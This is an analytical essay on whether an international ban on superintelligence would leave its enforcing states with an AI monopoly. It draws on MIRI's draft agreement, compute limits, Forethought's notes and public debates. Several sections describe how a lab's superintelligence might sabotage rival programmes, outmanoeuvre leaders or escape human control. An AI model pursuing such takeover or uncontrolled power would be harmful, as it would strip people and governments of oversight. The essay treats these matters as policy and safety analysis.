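# Enforcer exemptions in an AI ban and the risk of an AI monopoly

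## What an AI ban is and who would enforce it

An AI ban is an agreement that prohibits training or developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated limit, either temporarily or indefinitely. The proposals that drew the most attention in 2025 and 2026 target superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their supporters mostly want a treaty, since a ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere. The most likely enforcer is an international body led by the strongest states, which have the satellites, intelligence services and control over chip supply needed to enforce a treaty. That body and the states that direct it together make up the ban authority.

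Suppose the United States, China and a handful of other powers sign such an agreement, close the largest AI projects and send inspectors to data centres around the world. If nothing stops those same states from building the forbidden system themselves at a site no inspector visits, an agreement meant to prevent anyone from having superintelligence would leave only them able to build it. They would have an enforcer exemption, which is freedom from a prohibition for those who enforce it. The exemption is formal if the text of the agreement grants it, and practical if nobody is able to inspect or punish the enforcers.

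### Training, compute and chips

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. They pass a very large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers a little at a time to improve the network's output. Training the most capable systems takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

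Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total spent on a training run measures the run's size. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a yardstick (they speak of "H100-equivalents"), can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Training in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s working for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore perform about

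10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A ban can use these units to prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP and unregistered clusters above a set number of H100-equivalents. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would last a thousand days, so a cheat can use fewer chips by training for longer but cannot easily reduce both chips and time. As researchers find more efficient methods, a fixed FLOP cap will allow more capable systems each year unless someone, presumably the ban authority, lowers it.

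The argument that an AI ban could be enforced depends on chips. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty banning superintelligence, makes this argument in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Nvidia, an American firm, designs the large majority of the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips. It needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The data centres that house the chips draw as much power as a small city and are easy to spot from above. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

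A state that controls one link in the chip supply chain can deny chips to a country that refuses the ban. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have this power today, while most countries do not. Denying chips works much better against newcomers than against the states that hold this power. No single government controls the whole chain, so the Netherlands or Taiwan could in principle cut off an American programme that broke the rules. But an embargo stops only new deliveries. Installed chips would keep working for years, so a state with a large stock when the ban begins could finish a good deal of training before the shortage slowed it down.

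Miotti expects this means of enforcement to weaken. He writes that algorithms will improve and hardware will get smaller and more efficient, and that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence may be too small to monitor. He gives this as a reason to act quickly. It is also a reason to worry about enforcers, because a great power could easily hide a project small enough for a terrorist group to hide.

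### Three routes to a monopoly

An enforcer could become the sole holder of advanced AI if the ban's text formally exempted it. The usual precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five states as nuclear powers and required the other members to forgo nuclear weapons. An AI equivalent might forbid companies and most countries to develop superintelligence while letting named governments continue for defence or research. Other countries would know about the exemption from the start and could refuse to sign.

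A covert project is secret AI development by a party that claims to obey the ban. It could happen even under a text that binds everyone equally, as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, does. Any state could try this, but the leading enforcers would have advantages. They would know where inspectors look. Much of the evidence against cheats would come from the enforcers' own satellites and signals interception, which arms controllers call national technical means, and they could withhold any evidence that implicated them. They would also hold many chips for permitted uses, and a forbidden run on those chips might go unnoticed.

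The remaining route to a monopoly is an authorised project, which involves no cheating. The ban authority itself builds the AI that it forbids everyone else to build, perhaps in one closely guarded laboratory. Supporters see this as a way to get the benefits of AI without a race. The project would be a deliberate monopoly, and the danger lies in who ends up controlling it. A ban could also gradually lead to such a monopoly. For example, an exemption for safety research could grow until the laboratory that holds it is the only one in the world still working on advanced systems.

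In all three cases it matters whether "the enforcers" means the authority's staff or its dominant member states. Inspectors and officials do not own data centres or command armies. They can take bribes, leak secrets or ignore violations, but they could hardly train a superintelligence by themselves unless the agreement gave them a laboratory. The states that pay for the authority and supply its intelligence already have chips, engineers and secret sites. Even with honest inspectors, the danger would remain if the authority's largest funder could keep them out of a particular building. Under an authorised project the staff matter more because they would have custody of the system. A government could seize it from them, or they could try to keep it from every government.

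### The monopoly argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The states that enforce an AI ban are exempt from it, or nobody inspects them effectively.
2. They can develop advanced AI without others noticing in time to respond.
3. Other states' compliance makes this more valuable to them than it would be in an open race.
4. Sole possession of advanced AI gives lasting dominance.

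If all four premises hold, a ban is likely to end with its enforcers in lasting control of the most powerful technology there is. Together, the premises describe a covert project. Enforcers with a formal exemption or an authorised project could succeed without premise 2 because they could build in the open, though rivals who can see the work can also threaten to leave the ban over it. The argument can be fairly weak even if each premise is plausible. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%.

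The second premise is a matter of degree. Shlomit Wagman writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that Washington cannot be sure that Beijing is complying, and Beijing cannot be sure that no American laboratory has continued in secret. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and in that field nobody expects to catch every offender. She calls perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating detectable, and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. Verification is therefore best judged by how likely it is to expose a secret project, and how long before the project is finished.

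The natural comparison for the third premise is the current AI race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size may not last long enough to use. If every rival had stopped work, the enforcer could open a lead of several years. But it would lose the open research and commercial money that a race supplies, and it would be less afraid of coming second.

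Miotti's answer addresses the last two premises together. He argues that no state should want anyone, including its own laboratories, to build a system that could defeat any government's army and police. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an enforcer that secretly builds one will lose along with everyone else rather than gain dominance. This argument works only while the leaders of the enforcing states believe it, and some of the people closest to the technology do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. A government that agreed with him, and whose rivals were complying with the ban, would have a strong motive to build a superintelligence itself.

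### Calls for a ban, and what governments did

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. According to Miotti, they included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions had been met.

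Miotti's own proposal, from June 2026, covers enforcement in more detail. Each member country would ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on its territory. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outside countries that tried to develop it. He wants members to "trust but verify", yet every penalty he lists falls on countries outside the group, and he does not discuss what would happen if the member with the most chips broke the ban at home. That September, he pressed governments again in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging them not to wait for another warning shot. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a law against the most advanced AI.

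The companies were meanwhile discussing a slowdown rather than a ban. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that adversaries without such qualms would catch up. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their call for pacing was a bid for regulatory capture.

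Most of Amodei's plan was still a proposal. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the firm commitment was to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to the company, which Anthropic promised at once and Altman said OpenAI would also do. Common limits on the rate of progress and an agreement with China would need government involvement. Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while letting each side keep its deterrent. He also accepted that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. A slowdown on those terms leaves the leader ahead, and a Chinese official could reasonably see that as a mild form of the advantage that critics fear from a ban.

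At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

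Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would matter little because research at the company continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it changed when dangerous capabilities would arrive by a median of two to three days, though he suspected his model slightly understated the effect. He would rather see an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious effort to negotiate an international slowdown.

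There has been less movement between governments. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

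Two days later the leaders met again, in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). That dispute would also arise in any negotiation over a ban, because the United States already uses against China the chip supply controls that would help to enforce one.

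## The case that a ban would hand its enforcers a monopoly

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in a November 2025 debate that a ban on superintelligence could create a monopoly. He was debating the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute. The host, Liron Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Ball argued that if a prohibition lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, they need research to reach that agreement. He thinks they can't do this research on paper, because someone has to build the system, or large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. The ban would let only a specially sanctioned group do that, and then "you have a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". He thought this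 could be dangerous, and he doubted that governments would cooperate well enough to bring such a ban about.

He said little more about a global body. Later in the debate he said he feared tyranny most, more than losing a race to China. He described a society in which a few people control "a tool of violence", a middle class lives off legal privileges and a large underclass has hardly any say. He thought many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make that outcome substantially more likely, but he did not explain how licensing would lead to it.

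Ball's objection depends on the ban being conditional. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) collects the written exchanges that preceded the debate. In one of them, Ball wrote that he would have kept silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had thought that part was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. Ball's distinction is still sound, because a permanent ban with no research exemption gives nobody a sanctioned laboratory, although it does nothing to stop a covert project.

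Tegmark's immediate reply did not address the cartel, but the model he proposed offers an answer. He wants AI companies to satisfy independent experts before they release a system, as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. That agency decides which drugs companies may sell but does not make drugs itself.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, explains why this answer works better within a country than between countries. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, wants governments to be able to restrain AI, and his essay is the most careful statement of the objection. A domestic regulator, he argues, can approve or refuse each step without controlling any AI. A company submits a safety case, a documented argument that its next system will be safe, and officials with no stake in the race keep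 its secrets. Rival powers have no neutral party to do this job. If an American project showed its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the methods would reach the Chinese government and any covert project it was running.

Governments could respond by pooling their secrets, which pushes them towards a single joint project. They could approve nothing, though Carlsmith doubts they could keep that up for decades. Or one state or coalition could impose limits on everyone else while approving its own work. Pooling secrets or imposing limits on others would leave the enforcers with the only advanced AI, even if nobody wanted that. Carlsmith leaves room for arrangements that nobody has worked out yet, such as AI-assisted checks of safety cases, so governments may be able to resist the pressure towards a monopoly.

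Enforcing a ban also gives the enforcer power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a former US government adviser on chip export controls, contrasts AI chips with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity, but chips have countless legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous uses without intruding on the rest, and concluded that there was probably none. Whoever ran a severe system of chip controls would therefore hold great power even if they never trained a model. One commenter added that the enforcer would need its own advanced AI to sift the surveillance data. This worry is weak for a ban that covers only the largest clusters, since few people own one, but it grows stronger as algorithms improve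 and the ban authority lowers its limits to keep up.

### From one laboratory to world power

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why sole possession of AI might bring dominance even though sole possession of nuclear weapons did not. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not come to rule the world. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work, has to decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would by default also control the later systems that the first ones help to build.

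Suppose AI then speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else is still working towards AGI. The project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, sabotage other powers' AI programmes or disarm those powers without bloodshed. It would give power back only if it chose to. Forethought calls this speculative and describes the note as work in progress.

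The outcome depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. Speed matters because rivals need time to notice and respond. Scale is how far the rapid progress goes before it runs into limits, and if it stalls early, other states' armies will still matter. Concentration is how much of the work the project can do without outsiders, such as chip makers, who might withhold supplies. Forethought says that nobody knows how high any of the three will be, and that nobody can yet rule out all three being high.

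A ban would slow a covert project by limiting its chips, but with its rivals stopped the project may not need to be fast. The ban also changes which developers remain. Forethought thinks a private company is the developer least likely to become a de facto world government, because its own state can watch it and take it over. No one has that power over a state, though other countries can threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless it shares the system with them. A consortium of governments is harder to threaten, since it has more military force and fewer adversaries outside it, and it may contain the whole chip supply chain. A ban authority that included the major powers and the chip-making countries would be such a consortium. Forethought still prefers a consortium to a single government because the other members can resist one that turns authoritarian, though this protects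 members better than it protects the countries left out.

Such dominance might also last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a regime that keeps a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. A dictator today depends on human officials and soldiers, who can change their minds. And a world government would have no competing states to displace it.

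*The perpetual technological cage*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the first countries to build superintelligence would stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers did with non-proliferation treaties. They might offer some money and technology in return for cooperation, and would use force if necessary. The author thinks this would be worse than nuclear non-proliferation, which limited only weapons, because a monopoly on superintelligence "would limit the means of invention itself".

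The author gives this as a reason for signing the Statement on Superintelligence. In the post, the monopoly comes before the prohibition, so this is an argument against letting the United States and China build superintelligence at all. It counts against an AI ban only if the ban still lets them build it.

### Intent, drift and capture

Some enforcers might plan a monopoly from the start and sign the ban to hold everyone else back. Whether they work covertly or under a formal exemption, their leaders would have to sustain the plan for years, possibly through a change of government, and believe they can control the AI they are building.

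Exemptions can expand from good motives. A ban authority might exempt safety research, then find that it needs larger models to study the dangers of larger models, and better AI to catch cheats. Each expansion looks defensive, especially if members suspect a rival of cheating. In a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related danger. He warns that if a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from civilian to military hands, with less transparency and democratic oversight and a higher risk of an AI-assisted coup. He lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong but does not estimate its likelihood.

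The laboratory could drift into a monopoly even if it works openly and nobody wants one. This would require safety research to make the laboratory's systems much more capable, which is likely if Ball is right that researchers must build a system to test it. The members would also have to let the laboratory keep growing. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, transparency requirements and several independent oversight bodies as safeguards. Members could also threaten to restart their own programmes, but that threat weakens as the laboratory gets further ahead.

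In the remaining version, a faction captures the ban authority. The faction might be a group of officials, one member government, or the circle around one leader. A faction that seizes an authority with its own laboratory gets the most advanced AI in the world. If the authority has only inspectors and a register of chips, the faction gets the power to harass rivals and shut down their data centres, but would still have to build the AI. Member states could take the authority back from officials acting alone, but would find it much harder to dislodge one of the larger member states.

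MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), briefly discusses the power that governments would gain at home. It recommends multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency measures. Similar safeguards in the ban authority would probably work best against officials, because they would have to break rules in front of colleagues from other countries.

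| | Intent | Drift | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enforcers are exempt or uninspected | Needed | Needed, usually as a research exemption | Needed for the faction |
| 2. Nobody notices in time | Needed if the project is covert | Not needed | Needed until the faction has control |
| 3. Others' compliance makes a monopoly more valuable | Needed as a motive | Not needed, though others must keep complying | Not needed |
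| 4. Sole possession gives lasting dominance | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Further conditions | Leaders believe they can control the system | Research raises capability and nobody halts its growth | The authority has something worth capturing |

Drift drops two of the covert project's four premises but adds two conditions of its own, so it is not necessarily more likely. If each premise and condition has a probability of 80%, both scenarios come to 41%. Drift is worth taking seriously because its conditions look easier to meet. Carlsmith, for example, sees continued alignment research as the main purpose of a slowdown, so an exemption for it would have respectable backers, and no government would have to lie to get one.

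### When sole possession would not give dominance

All three versions rely on the last premise, which fails if the monopolist cannot control the system. Forethought assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend. When a commenter on the LessWrong post raised the same condition, the poster accepted it and agreed that losing control is the primary risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of controlling a superintelligence can therefore assign a probability of at most 10% to the claim that owning one brings lasting dominance.

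In the debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI companies continue without safety regulation. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, which he later said he had made up on the spot, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025), another podcast's edition of the debate. If Tegmark is right, an enforcer that secretly built a superintelligence would probably lose control of it, just as anyone else would, whereas Ball's estimate makes who holds it the main concern. But Tegmark's estimate is for unregulated development, and an enforcer whose rivals had stopped could work more slowly and carefully. A ban that allows more time for safety could therefore also make a monopoly more achievable.

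Miotti argues that no state should want a superintelligence it cannot control, and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a moratorium can, under certain conditions, serve a state's own interest. But Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI and supports an international agreement, conceded on the Clearer Thinking podcast that wielding a superintelligence would bring enormous power, which states could find very attractive. If such a state wrongly believed it could control the system, the attempt would end in disaster and give no one a monopoly.

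The last premise can also fail because turning intelligence into power takes time and material. Equipping an army or automating most of an economy takes mines, power stations and factories, and other states would see them being built by satellite. If the build-up took three years and rivals worked out what was happening after one, they would have two years to restart their own programmes, cut off supplies or attack the site. The enforcer would therefore have to hide or explain the build-up as well as keep the training secret.

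Some of the actions on Forethought's list would need much less industrial capacity. A superintelligence might sabotage rival projects, persuade foreign leaders or outmanoeuvre them using little more than computers and a network connection. Whether it could neutralise a nuclear-armed state by these means is probably the biggest uncertainty in the argument, and nobody has direct evidence. An authorised laboratory would have less to hide in any case. Its members might welcome new factories for the goods they produced, and object only once the laboratory no longer needed their consent.

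## The case for a ban that binds its enforcers too

Ball's sanctioned laboratory depends on an exception in the ban, but two detailed draft agreements would hold the enforcing states to the same rules as everyone else. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It shares much of its wording with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

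The MIRI agreement would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, to give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the agreement, accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

### Duties that fall on every party

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Each party also gives up work that would bring superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. These promises cover a government's own laboratories as well as companies. If a party exceeds the limits without permission, the agreement presumes that it is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever purpose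 it claims.

The main limits are numerical.

| Activity | Rule for every party |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report the code, data and expected compute, and get approval first |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Holding connected or co-located chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |

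The run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP worked out earlier would be 35 times the main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of that year. Most countries have never trained a model that large and would lose little. The United States and China, the likely enforcers, would lose the most from the training limit because they would have to stop work they are already doing.

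Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Running very efficiently, such a cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, or in about five years at the lower efficiency assumed in the earlier example. Each party has 120 days to find its larger clusters and either move them to declared sites or declare the sites where they already are. It must then update its register of chips at least every 90 days. Private owners may keep their chips and use them remotely.

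Limits on compute would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today (3^5 × 10^24). Parties therefore also give up research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, may continue. An enforcer would probably find the research rules the easiest to break, since Scher and colleagues admit that work on a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

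### One class of member, unequal members

Both AI drafts borrow language from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they address their prohibitions to "each Party" instead of creating two classes of member. Their drafters say the nuclear treaty limits a threat that already exists, while the AI drafts would prevent one from existing. No government has a superintelligence to give up, so equal terms are much easier to negotiate now than they would be later. As a precedent, the drafters cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits using such weapons or transferring them to anyone.

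MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares a ban to the defensive alliances that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat. This comparison suits an agreement led by Washington and Beijing better than non-proliferation does, because the leading powers would be protecting themselves as well as policing others. But a member of this coalition might hope to take control of a superintelligence and use it, which an ally in an ordinary war cannot hope to do with the invading army.

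Even under these equal terms, the countries with the best models would keep their advantage, because parties could keep running models they trained before the ban. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that just running existing models did not obviously seem enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become far better at AI research since then. A ban signed today would leave its leading enforcers with tools that could help them do forbidden research, unless inspectors could tell what the models were being used for.

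The drafts also give the great powers more say in decisions than other members. The MIRI agreement starts with an Executive Council of only the United States and China, while the draft treaty reserves five of fifteen council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Neither draft allows a council member to build more than anyone else, but the councils do decide on exceptions.

### Where exemptions could return

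Article IV(4) of the MIRI agreement could still lead to something like Ball's laboratory. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Exceptions can cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with no upper limit. The technical body would oversee these runs, and any council member could veto an exception. On a two-member council, each member could veto an exception that favoured the other, but neither would have that reason to veto one that favoured both. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires approval from two-thirds of the council, ten votes out of fifteen, so two states could not make such a bargain alone.

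An exception would not suspend Article I, so no party could lawfully use one to build a superintelligence. But to approve a run above the compute limit, the director-general would have to predict what the resulting AI could do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. The prediction may be manageable for a system that reads medical scans, but it is much harder for a large general model built for safety tests, which is close to what Ball thinks researchers will need. MIRI describes the exceptions as specialised runs for purposes such as medicine or narrow safety work. Negotiators could write that restriction into the clause, or add a second limit that no exception may exceed.

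Article VII(5) of the draft treaty permits lighter checks at sites that are sensitive for national security. Foreign inspectors might have less physical access there and depend more on automated monitoring. This concession is intended to make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may refuse the ordinary checks. The technical body would still have to verify that nobody was using those sites for dangerous AI work. According to the treaty's notes, other members may see uneven checks as unfair, especially if the decisions about them are unbalanced. This clause seems more likely than any other to create a practical exemption, because the leading enforcers have many of the world's sensitive sites and a government planning a covert project would probably choose one.

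Both drafts create two legal classes, members and outsiders. Only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could help produce a superintelligence, and they normally may not sell either to outsiders. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of those countries' AI services and giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters. Members would gain the right to use monitored chips, but not the right to build AI systems that outsiders may not, and the authors want every country to join.

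Members would still differ in their ability to produce chips. Under the MIRI agreement, a sale of chipmaking equipment between two members needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could stop a third country from building its own industry. Other rules limit how the chipmaking countries can use their advantage. The council may cap annual chip production so that no party can stockpile enough for a breakout, a quick and open attempt to build what the ban forbids. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters. The coalition could probably enforce this against a small country, but it is less clear who would enforce it against the United States or China.

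An enforcer could also hide its research abroad. MIRI warns that a member might secretly move research to a country beyond the coalition's monitoring. Article VIII forbids parties to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research, and MIRI intends this rule to still apply to people and companies when they go abroad. Without monitoring in the host country, though, the coalition would depend mostly on intelligence and whistleblowers to detect violations.

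The way the ban ends could also leave room for a monopoly. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, "globally-monitored" AI development project. They leave the details open, and their fifteen articles do not settle who would run this project or control the system it built. Monitoring would let other countries watch the work and perhaps object in time, but it would not give them a share in the result.

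The MIRI agreement has no expiry date, and amending it takes a consensus of the council. Under the initial membership, the two largest developers could decide between themselves that the conditions had been met. Under the draft treaty, a single party could reject an amendment to the main text. That protects smaller countries from a deal between the great powers, but it could also let one obstinate government keep a ban in force after the danger had passed.

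### Why enforcers might obey

Like Miotti, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that a state could not control a superintelligence it built, and they call AI development "a race to suicide". They do not expect powerful states to obey out of respect for the rules, but they say a government that understood this danger would want to help enforce the ban out of self-interest. That reason to stop would apply even in a building no inspector could enter, because it does not depend on getting caught.

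A simple calculation shows how much depends on what a leader believes. Suppose the leader thinks a secret project has probability p of producing a superintelligence that the state can control, with value V to the leader. Otherwise it kills everyone, a loss of L. Ignore the risk of detection, and count the result of obeying as zero. Cheating then looks worthwhile on average only if

pV > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (V + L).

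Yudkowsky and Soares put p close to zero, which would make hardly any prize worth the gamble. They accept that a state might be reckless enough to try if it believed it had a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that some states may believe this. At those odds, the leader would obey the ban only if extinction were more than 19 times as bad as dominance was good.

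Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. This is a strong reason to sign a ban, since a working ban would reduce the danger from every country at once, but it is a weaker reason not to cheat in secret. A leader who believed the 10% figure would still be tempted to cheat unless they considered extinction more than nine times as bad as dominance would be good. Many leaders probably would, but the ban would then depend on their values as well as on the danger. They also cite a 2023 survey at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The "no winner" argument therefore works only if leaders are more pessimistic than many of the experts advising them.

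Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies. This is fair evidence that governments avoid acts they know to be suicidal. But North Korea built the weapons, believing it could control them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, so a leader who built one with the same belief would have no later chance to hold back.

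According to an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, some people who share MIRI's fears argue that powerful states may lack the strategic foresight to recognise the danger. They include David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI agreement. The article takes the more hopeful view that national security establishments will be aware of the stakes.

Both drafts rely on deterrence to restrain leaders who remain unconvinced. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take protective action against it, starting with sanctions and going as far as cyberattacks or military strikes. The article applies to members as well as outsiders, so on paper China could act against an American project, or the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a doubtful leader who faces the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain, all convinced that their survival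 is at stake. A small state would probably give way. If the doubtful leader governed the United States or China, the coalition would have lost one of its two strongest members, and the others would have to threaten a nuclear power with large armed forces. They might still do so if they believed that everyone would otherwise die, but the doubtful leader would have to judge whether they would carry out the threat.

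The authors call the incentive to cheat illusory, but a leader who believed in it could still act on it. MIRI accepts that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before others stop it, and that other states may then abandon the agreement and join the race. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects inside the agreement among the threats that could make it fail, and they say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. They write that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. A government that wrongly suspected a rival of cheating could face the same choice.

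## The case for one authorised international project

MIRI's draft ends with a monitored project that may one day build advanced AI, but does not say who would run it. Supporters of an authorised project would settle this at the start by giving several governments control of the only developer formally exempt from the ban. They accept a monopoly if it is shared, so their case depends on whether it would stay shared. American officials designed such an arrangement for atomic energy in 1946.

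### The Baruch Plan

The design came from a group of consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how the group concluded that inspections alone could not control the bomb. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, the group proposed a United Nations authority that would own and run all mining, refining and production of bomb material. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single power would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

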